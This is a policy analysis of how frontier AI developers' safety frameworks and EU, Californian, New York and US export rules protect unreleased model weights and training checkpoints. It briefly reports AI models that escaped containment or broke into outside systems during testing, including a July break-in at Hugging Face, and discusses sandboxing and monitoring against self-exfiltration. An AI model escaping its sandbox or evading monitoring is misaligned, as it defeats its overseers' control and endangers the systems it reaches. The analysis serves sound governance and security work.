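
Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to pause training a new model if it became as capable as an existing model whose required security was not yet in place. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy as version 3 in February 2026. Version 3.1, published that April, clarified that the company could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

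The rewrite replaced some of the old conditions with publications. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which it says quantify risk across its deployed models. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised how Anthropic reports on individual models between the regular reports. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, effective from July 2026, as current.

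Outsiders can learn more from regular reports than from a threshold that a company applies in private. But reports protect checkpoints less well, because a report on deployed models may appear months after those models' checkpoints were most exposed, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Reports help most when they change how the company guards its next training run.

The new threshold for AI research is also hard to apply to weights in training. In version 2.2, the threshold was whether a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, which testers can try to measure on a snapshot. In version 3.1, it is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress in AI capabilities as a whole, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate would take one. This threshold does not measure the productivity of individual researchers. A company can see the effect on overall progress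 only after its staff have used a model for some time, and by then the model's training checkpoints are old.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This gave it a reason to look for a new approach. It also published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

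The policy change left the existing security in place. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put states with novel methods outside its current protections, and version 2.2 of the policy had already excluded the same attackers from ASL-3. But the change removed the fixed consequence that would have followed if Anthropic's next model needed stronger protection.

### OpenAI's first rules and the two thresholds

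OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, describes OpenAI's plan to test for dangerous abilities at least once for every doubling of effective compute. That is twice as often as Anthropic's rule, which required testing at every fourfold increase, so a model would have less time to pass a threshold unnoticed. The post praises tying security and development to test results but expresses hope that OpenAI will lower the thresholds, which would bring protection in earlier in a run.

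OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) ties most of its testing to deployments. It has two thresholds for each dangerous ability. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

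| Threshold | Safeguards against misuse | Security for the weights | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Before release | "As they are developed" | May continue |
| Critical | During development as well | During development as well | Must halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

The rule for High capability suits checkpoints because it requires security earlier than safeguards. OpenAI can finish the misuse safeguards just before release, but it has to apply appropriate security controls to High models "as they are developed". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, mentions only the duty to have safeguards before a High model is released. A reader of the announcement alone would conclude that a High model needs no protection until launch.

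The framework is less clear about when OpenAI must find out that a model in training is High. It covers new deployments, including significant AI agents that only staff use. For models still in development, OpenAI promises to choose "an appropriate checkpoint" for assessment if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. The framework doesn't fix the checkpoint by compute, date or stage of training, so a team could comply by choosing one from early pretraining or from the last week of training.

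OpenAI's High security standard is a list of practices, such as encryption, limited access, multi-factor authentication, separate networks and outside audits. OpenAI says these should protect against external and internal adversaries, but it doesn't specify which ones they should be able to stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy named the attackers in and out of scope. A list of practices is easier to audit, but OpenAI's list doesn't show whether a helpful-only model is safe from a criminal syndicate.

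OpenAI's duty at the Critical threshold can begin before any test shows that a model has reached it, because the duty covers models that are "forecasted to reach" the threshold. In principle, this includes the first snapshot of a run that OpenAI expects to end at Critical, however weak that snapshot is. If the forecast is right, the rule avoids the weeks of exposure between a model crossing the threshold and OpenAI learning that it has.

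Under its framework, OpenAI must stop further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This condition doesn't require the safeguards to be in place, although elsewhere in the framework OpenAI also commits to having sufficient protections during development. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it announced the rewrite on 18 August, after concluding that Astra might be Critical. By then, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra and let work continue where it met the new requirements. Whether that counted as the promised halt depends on whether those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, which only OpenAI was in a position to decide.

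OpenAI also keeps a good deal of discretion in other areas. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what protection a model needs, but the company's leaders make the final decision and can act without the group. The board of directors can reverse their decisions. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI still protects its own models better than the other developer does.

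### OpenAI's new rules of 2026

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. In the announcement, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document sets the threshold for serious risk much lower, at one incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion.

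The document treats checkpoints unevenly. OpenAI promises encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls for "unreleased model weights", and its examples include logging and approval by more than one person. These controls don't depend on a capability finding, so on a plain reading they cover a weak snapshot as well as a finished model. But OpenAI's risk assessment process covers publicly deployed models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might evade oversight. OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high and may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable, but the document has no rule that an unacceptable risk must stop training.

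OpenAI gives two examples of what would trigger lighter tests, the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. These also don't set a date for testing during a first training run.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July exposed a weakness in any duty that depends on a company's estimate of its own model. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that requires protection above a certain capability cannot work if the developer wrongly thinks the model is below it. OpenAI's later monitoring rule instead uses a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as its reference point. Comparing a model with a known one still involves an estimate, but it is easier than judging whether the model could attack many well-protected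 systems without help.

OpenAI changed the starting point again in September, when *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that staff complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Under these guidelines, the type of run triggers the requirement, even if nobody has found a dangerous ability.

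卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The documentation must cover alignment training, isolation of the model and live monitoring. A colleague then looks for holes in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, the run pauses automatically. Staff must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a newly found flaw undermines the safety argument.

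The veto is a real change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the company's leaders can overrule or bypass the safety group. Even so, OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes. When the company published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and working on a framework to codify them. The guidelines also leave out pretraining, since they begin with reinforcement learning, and they mainly address what a model might do during its run. Isolating a model from the internet does not prevent too many employees from being able to copy its weights.

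In November OpenAI also set requirements for moving a model between the stages of research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and the review covers its safeguards as well as the model itself. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

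The move from research to internal use is particularly relevant to pre-release checkpoints. A model in internal use can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. Before OpenAI allows this, staff test whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. They also replay records of real programming work to see how it behaves. The company adds the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. A helpful-only version with no filters would therefore have to stay in the research stage or get an exception.

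OpenAI gives three reasons for keeping research under strict control. Models in research have not finished the safety training and reviews that release requires. Researchers sometimes run more agents together than any customer does, such as 10,000 on one mathematical problem. Training also involves enormous numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Each of these is a reason to guard a model at least as carefully before release as after, contrary to the assumption behind a rule that starts at launch. But they are reasons to isolate and monitor a running model, and they do little to establish how hard its stored weights should be to steal.

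### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is unusual in using RAND's security levels directly. Its September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommends SL3 for a model that greatly accelerates AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it. For dangerous biology, SL2 is less protection than Anthropic's ASL-3, which was meant to stop organised criminals, although the two companies define the ability differently.

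Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold set low enough to give staff some notice before a model reaches the dangerous level. After an alert, corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to policy text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong. An alert can come before release, so weights in training are not exempt, but the company decides how to respond after the alert. In 2025 it also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models with advanced research ability.

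The security levels are recommendations for the whole industry, not unconditional promises. Google DeepMind reasons that one company's security does little for society if others leave similar models exposed. This argument is fair for a model with several equals, but much weaker for a checkpoint more capable than anything an attacker could get elsewhere, because the theft itself creates the exposure.

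Meta's February 2025 framework allowed only a core research team to access a high-risk model before release, and called for protection against theft. If the risk was critical, Meta would stop development and let only a few experts use the model. But it promised security at this level only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which made its commitment to protect the most dangerous checkpoints more conditional than its commitment for high-risk ones.

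Microsoft's framework, from the same month, provided for early tests during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment. High-risk models had to be secured against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and Microsoft would pause development if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. Amazon's commitment was mainly about release, with a promise not to deploy a model that had passed a critical threshold unless suitable safeguards were in place. In August 2025, xAI described a general standard of security good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its models. This standard did not depend on a test result.

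In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. It calls for suspending development or deployment if a model crosses a red line. Many leading Chinese developers release their weights for anyone to download, so a checkpoint's secrecy matters to them only until the release, unless testing leads them to cancel the release. The checkpoint's integrity matters throughout, because everyone who downloads the model would receive whatever an intruder had planted in it.

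The table compares the main frameworks on the points that affect a checkpoint.

| Framework | What starts the duty | Weights still in training | If protection is not ready | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Failure to rule out a dangerous ability | Covered, with a pause for comparable models | Interim measures or deletion | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
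| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Capability thresholds, with regular risk reports | Pausing is optional | No commitment to pause alone | Anthropic, with outside review on request |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | High or Critical finding, or a Critical forecast | Security at High, all protections at Critical | Halt at Critical until a standard exists | Company leaders, whom the board can reverse |
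| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Mostly deployment | Basic controls for all unreleased weights | No deployment; no stated rule for training | Company leaders |
| OpenAI, safety-case guidelines (2026) | Starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run | Covered from reinforcement learning on | The run stops | Senior reviewers, each with a veto |
| OpenAI, stage reviews (2026) | Moving a model to the next stage | Isolation and monitoring | Training can stop | OpenAI's safety review |
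| Google DeepMind (2025) | A test score at the alert threshold | Covered if the alert comes in time | Response plan | Company councils |
| Meta (2025) | High or critical risk | Limited access and security | Development stops at critical | Meta |
| Microsoft (2025) | A high-risk result | Early tests during pretraining | Development pauses | Microsoft |

Most of these duties start with a finding about capability, so any weakness in the tests also weakens the protection. If a developer tests a model late, it will also protect it late, without breaking its own rules. The exceptions are the basic controls for unreleased weights and the reviews that OpenAI ties to a type of run or a stage of development. Staff can predict when those duties will start.

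### Vague rules and the case for flexibility

Critics object that developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy paper, contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which the government sorts into hazard categories, each with required safeguards. The paper proposes that federal agencies publish a common hazard scale for AI within six months and that independent examiners work inside the companies. It argues that outsiders now usually arrive only after something has gone wrong.

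A common scale would make it harder for two companies to protect the same ability differently, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have done with biology. It wouldn't settle when in a training run the protection should begin. A laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is about to handle and can choose the containment beforehand, but an AI developer may know only that its model is more capable than it was last week. A hazard scale for AI would therefore need a rule for models that nobody has assessed yet, such as treating a new run as at least as dangerous as the developer's best existing model.

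Developers answer that fixed rules go out of date and can make safety work worse. Anthropic's experience in 2024 supports them to some extent. The three-day delay gave its testers time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities, and meeting the deadline might have produced a poorer test. The sixfold buffer was stated precisely, but nobody could measure it. OpenAI's experience also supports them. The company wrote most of its framework before its models could work on their own for long periods, and it has described the framework as unsuited to its newer systems.

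But the delay is known only because a date had been set. Nobody outside OpenAI could show that it had chosen an inappropriate checkpoint for assessment, because "appropriate" has no agreed meaning. Flexibility about methods is much easier to defend than flexibility about timing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed flexibility about methods by letting staff use whatever interim measure was quickest, as long as it gave the same level of assurance. A framework could do the same for checkpoints by fixing when protection must start and which attackers it must stop, and leaving the choice of controls to the security team.

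Even a precise rule holds only as long as the company is willing to keep it. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. TensorFeed, an AI news site, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a voluntary policy and a separate document for legal compliance, and suggests that a company can't quietly withdraw from the second. The promises most relevant to checkpoints, such as halting a training run, have mostly been in the voluntary policies.

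Developers also cite competition as a reason not to make their commitments too strict. A company that stops a run alone bears all the losses while its rivals continue. OpenAI and Anthropic have both turned to shared rules to address this problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for common safety standards, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

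## What laws and official codes ask for before release

In late 2026, the laws that matter most to a frontier developer are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. All three cover unreleased models to some extent, but none sets a security level for a particular checkpoint.

### Security under the EU's code of practice

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models of the day. It presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

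Independent experts worked out the details in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), completed on 10 July. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the same duties. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

Under Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to protect their models and physical infrastructure "along the entire model lifecycle" against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. Selling access to a model doesn't end the duty, so a snapshot left in storage after launch still needs protection.

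A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. For this comparison, the glossary defines "model" as a single version, so a developer can apply the exemption to one snapshot at a time. Read literally, the exemption removes the whole commitment, including the measures against sabotage. The exemption suits early snapshots poorly because they can need protection from tampering before they are worth stealing.

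Measure 6.1 requires a Security Goal that names the attackers the developer intends to stop, taking into account the "current and expected capabilities" of its models. It must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code's glossary describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. RAND describes the attackers that SL3 should stop in almost the same way. The Code counts senior researchers and AI models that try to copy themselves out as insiders, so it has no general exception for the "sophisticated" insiders that Anthropic excluded from ASL-3.

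Measure 6.2 allows a developer to introduce the required security in stages as the model's capabilities grow. The security goal is therefore based on what the model is expected to become, but the protection in place during development can match its current capabilities. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities require which stage. A developer could reasonably start a training run with basic controls and add the rest later, but it would need to know when the model required the next stage, and test results can arrive weeks late.

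Appendix 4 lists objectives for unreleased weights, with a measure for each. The main ones are:

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls, with alerts when someone tries |
| Protect stored and moving files | Strong encryption, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
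| Protect weights in use | Hardware-protected computing, "as appropriate" |
| Limit access through software | Approval of each person and program, checked at least every six months |
| Reduce the risk from insiders | Background checks, and few people with direct access |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Sandboxes that isolate the model |
| Prevent sabotage of training | Checks of the training data for tampering |

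A developer may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective. The register may be the most useful one for checkpoints, because a company can't protect or delete a copy on a researcher's laptop if it doesn't know the copy exists. The measure against sabotage is weaker because it doesn't cover changes to a stored snapshot. A developer that follows the list exactly would still need to check its files' fingerprints to detect such changes.

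### Tests during a run and access for evaluators

Measure 1.2 requires lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout the lifecycle. A developer can set these points by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access or the tools the model can use. The tests may be automatic and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The developer must describe and justify its trigger points in a framework. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can read the framework without redactions and ask why the company chose those points. By comparison, outsiders could hardly object to any choice OpenAI made under its promise to choose "an appropriate checkpoint".

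The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and again if something later undermines the case that its risks are acceptable. A developer could therefore finish a first training run with only light tests, unless one of them gave a reason to test more thoroughly.

Under Measures 4.1 and 4.2, a signatory may continue training or otherwise developing a model only if it finds the model's risks acceptable, with a safety margin for later improvements and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. If it can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must deal with them before proceeding. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but this condition still applies to it as a signatory. The condition is less definite than that commitment, because the developer sets the level of acceptable risk and can proceed once it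 has added enough protection.

Full evaluations also give more people access to unreleased models. Qualified outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. They should get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, when the work requires it. They may also need access to the model's internal signals. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, so outside evaluators could have a helpful-only version for four weeks before launch. Developers must account for the security risk and add suitable protection.

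Measure 3.5 extends this access past the launch by giving an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may provide access through its own systems, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the weights. It may also set stricter security and choose fewer evaluators for the less protected version. The Code leaves it to the developer to reconcile the need for outside study of this helpful-only version with tighter security, and access through the developer's own systems does this best.

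### When the EU's duties start

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run, after any smaller experimental runs. Everything the provider later does with the model belongs to the same lifecycle, so a snapshot from the first day, the base model and the helpful-only version all count as stages of one model.

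A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will do so. Developers reserve computing time long before they use it, so the guidelines expect them to estimate a run's total compute before it starts. A common estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Take the hypothetical model with a trillion weights, train it on 50 trillion tokens and assume that it uses every weight for every token. The run takes 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At a steady pace over 90 days, it passes 10²⁵ on day 3. But the developer already knew from its plan that this would happen, so the two weeks start before training does.

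The notification reports an amount of compute and how the developer estimated it, so the Commission can't learn from it what the model will be able to do. A signatory must also have a confirmed safety framework within four weeks of notifying. Established developers already have frameworks, but a newcomer could train for weeks without a confirmed one. If it made its estimate on the first day of training, it could notify on day 14 and confirm its framework on day 42, when the run was 47 per cent complete.

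A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, for example by citing forecasts of its test scores. It can't base the argument on planned safeguards, and the duties for that class still apply while the Commission considers the case. Both rules suit unfinished models, because their safeguards may not exist yet and the forecasts may be wrong.

### Models that never reach the market

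Lawyers disagree about whether these duties bind a developer before release. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap, because the models that broke out of their tests that summer were still in development. The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* similarly advises that internal models are generally outside the Act.

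Weil notes two exceptions in the Commission's guidelines. A model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that decides which customers to ban might fall under the second, but one that writes code for a product is harder to classify because it depends on whether that work is essential.

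Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use and tests them against several objections, including the Act's exception for scientific research and development. The duty to notify before training ends is another reason to doubt that the Act applies only from release, since it would be odd to require notice about a model the law did not yet cover. However, the guidelines aren't binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

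If a company later sells the finished model in Europe, the European Commission can treat the earlier checkpoints as part of that model's lifecycle. Its case for applying EU rules is weaker for a research model that the company never means to release, and weaker still for a run that the company cancels. But the theft of either could do as much damage as the theft of a model about to go on sale.

### Enforcement by late 2026

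The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers, which it lists in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, include demanding information, testing a model, requiring measures against risk and having a model withdrawn. It usually holds informal talks with the developer first. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A recent package of amendments delayed other parts of the Act but not these powers.

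The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents after their models broke into outside systems, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

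Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission may have a stronger case against OpenAI than if only a research model had been involved, because the released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July break-in. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report that incident but may not require reports of future ones.

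By late November the Commission had sent both companies a further request, asking how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also covers an open letter in which several organisations complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

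### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have started a training run intended to exceed that amount. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it.

Two parts of the framework concern models before release. The developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company. It must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use, by default every three months. SB 53 names modification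 as well as transfer, so it addresses tampering more directly than the EU's list of measures.

SB 53 requires developers to describe their security practices but doesn't set a minimum standard. A developer that published modest practices and followed them would comply. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes these voluntary commitments enforceable while they remain in the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

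SB 53 also has a narrow duty to report theft. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and the developer then has 15 days to report it. The EU's Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, even if nobody was hurt. A stolen checkpoint may cause no visible harm for months, so the Californian rule is likely to miss the period when a warning would be most useful.

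Compute from later training counts towards SB 53's threshold, as Huxiu also notes. A base model trained with 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations would fall just under the 10²⁶ threshold. Reinforcement learning with 3.75 per cent as much compute, the share reported for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, would bring the total to 1.006 × 10²⁶, so the rule would cover the model even though the gain in ability took little compute.

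New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. It sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These additions do more to inform the state after an incident than to increase the protection developers must give checkpoints. Huxiu reports that an Illinois law lists development itself among its triggers, but that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still depend on deployment.

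### A Californian bill that began with training

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would instead have imposed duties before training began. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to put in place reasonable protection against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, including by "advanced persistent threats", a term that security specialists use mainly for state-backed hackers. They would also have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut everything down, including the training run.

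These duties would have put protection in place before the first snapshot, so a model that became dangerous would already have been protected before its developer found out. They would also have gone beyond SB 53 by requiring a certain quality of security as well as a published description. But the bill only required protection "appropriate in light of the risks" of the covered model, so a developer could have argued that an early snapshot needed less protection. Regulators could have replied that the risks were those of the model the company was training.

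In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection applies to every law that uses a compute threshold, including the one he signed a year later. The second is weaker when weights are stolen, because the thief then decides where and how the model is used.

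### An export rule that would have split a run in two

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. The rule didn't cover models with published weights, or any model less powerful than the best of those.

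In the hypothetical 90-day run, training passes 10²⁶ operations on day 30, so this control would have covered a snapshot from day 31 but not one from day 29. The two files would be the same size and would score about the same on nearly any test. A company with data centres in several countries would have needed to track the compute used to train each snapshot, to avoid exporting one without a licence through an automatic backup.

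A cut-off based on compute already used also gives a developer a reason to move a file early. The developer could send the day-29 snapshot abroad and finish the training there. The rule partly addressed this by also covering weights produced abroad with advanced chips subject to American controls. SB 53 and the EU's notification duty instead count the compute a developer intends to use, so they cover a company from the start of a run that it plans to take past the threshold.

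On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it. The announcement didn't replace the rule with any new control on weights, which left the general export rules. Those depend mostly on the recipient and the purpose. They restrict dealings with embargoed countries and listed organisations, and exports that a company knows will support certain military uses or weapons of mass destruction. They can stop a developer from sending a checkpoint to the wrong customer, but they don't require it to protect the checkpoint from theft.

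### What each trigger misses

These laws and proposals rely on four kinds of event to start a duty, and most of them combine more than one.

| Trigger | Where it appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | SB 1047; the lifecycle in the EU's guidelines | How much protection a weak snapshot needs |
| Compute | AI Act (10²⁵); SB 53 and the 2025 export rule (10²⁶) | Capable models that took little compute |
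| Capability | The EU Code's staged security and limits on risk | Abilities that nobody has tested for yet |
| Release | Full assessment under the EU Code; most disclosure under SB 53 | Everything before launch, and models that never launch |

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but developers can achieve more with the same amount over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been roughly tripling what a given amount of compute could achieve each year. If that continued, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the compute. That would be just above the EU's threshold but far below California's. A low threshold, however, can cover too many models. The leaders of the group that drafted the EU's security chapter assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but warned that,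 by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years. If most of those are well behind the frontier, their developers will have to argue for exemptions, and the AI Office's small staff will have to review the requests.

A capability trigger tracks risk most closely, but it depends on tests that may be late or wrong, as companies' own thresholds do. A trigger at the start of training needs no test, and a developer can prepare for it. It works best for duties that make sense at any level of capability, such as keeping a register of copies or checking that nobody has altered them. It is poorly suited to deciding whether a snapshot needs protection against a foreign intelligence service, because nothing has changed at that point except that training has begun.

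## What it costs to apply the strictest security early

A developer could avoid relying on late or mistaken capability tests by giving every checkpoint the strictest protection from the first training step. That would mean SL5, the level on RAND's scale meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. SL5 requires buildings and chips that take years to produce, and it slows the work of nearly everyone who uses the weights.

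Some of these costs are fixed. A secure data centre costs about the same whether it holds one checkpoint or a thousand, and the developer can reuse it for the next model. Running costs, such as the hours researchers lose to security reviews, grow with the number of checkpoints protected and how long each is protected. Starting protection early in a training run mainly adds running costs if the developer already has a secure site large enough for training.

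### Buildings, chips and staff

Construction is probably the largest cost that anyone has estimated. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the American think tank IFP, Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who was also the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a government-led programme lasting two to three years, in which the government would own the sites and run them in partnership with companies. The cost estimate covers whole data centres, some of which companies might have built anyway, so the security alone would cost less.

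*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a site would require. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, whose technical group has about a hundred specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though not all contributors necessarily endorse the whole draft. The standard is designed to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, far more resources than the small professional team in the EU's code of practice.

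Under the draft, the weights stay in buildings that follow American rules for rooms holding intelligence secrets. Such rooms normally have no windows, ban wireless devices and are shielded to stop electronic signals from leaking out. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.

The chips need new features too. For example, a chip must keep its memory secret from the computer that controls it, even if an attacker has taken over that computer. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection. Manufacturers must include such features before they finalise a chip's design, so AI companies must ask for them years ahead. A company could instead limit its chips to a few combined operations that it has checked for leaks, but this would make its software harder to write.

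A company would interview the staff with the most access, check their references, monitor them closely, screen them again every 13 months and restrict what they do after leaving. It can write these rules in a few weeks, but vetting people takes much longer, and some researchers might prefer to work for a rival without such rules.

### Why a failed test comes too late

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives a range of three to six months. Thiergart and colleagues put facilities, hardware and staff first because companies can't add them at short notice. They leave many other necessary controls to later versions.

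| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Building the option of SL5 | About two to four years from March 2026 |
| Activating SL5 once the option exists | Up to six months |
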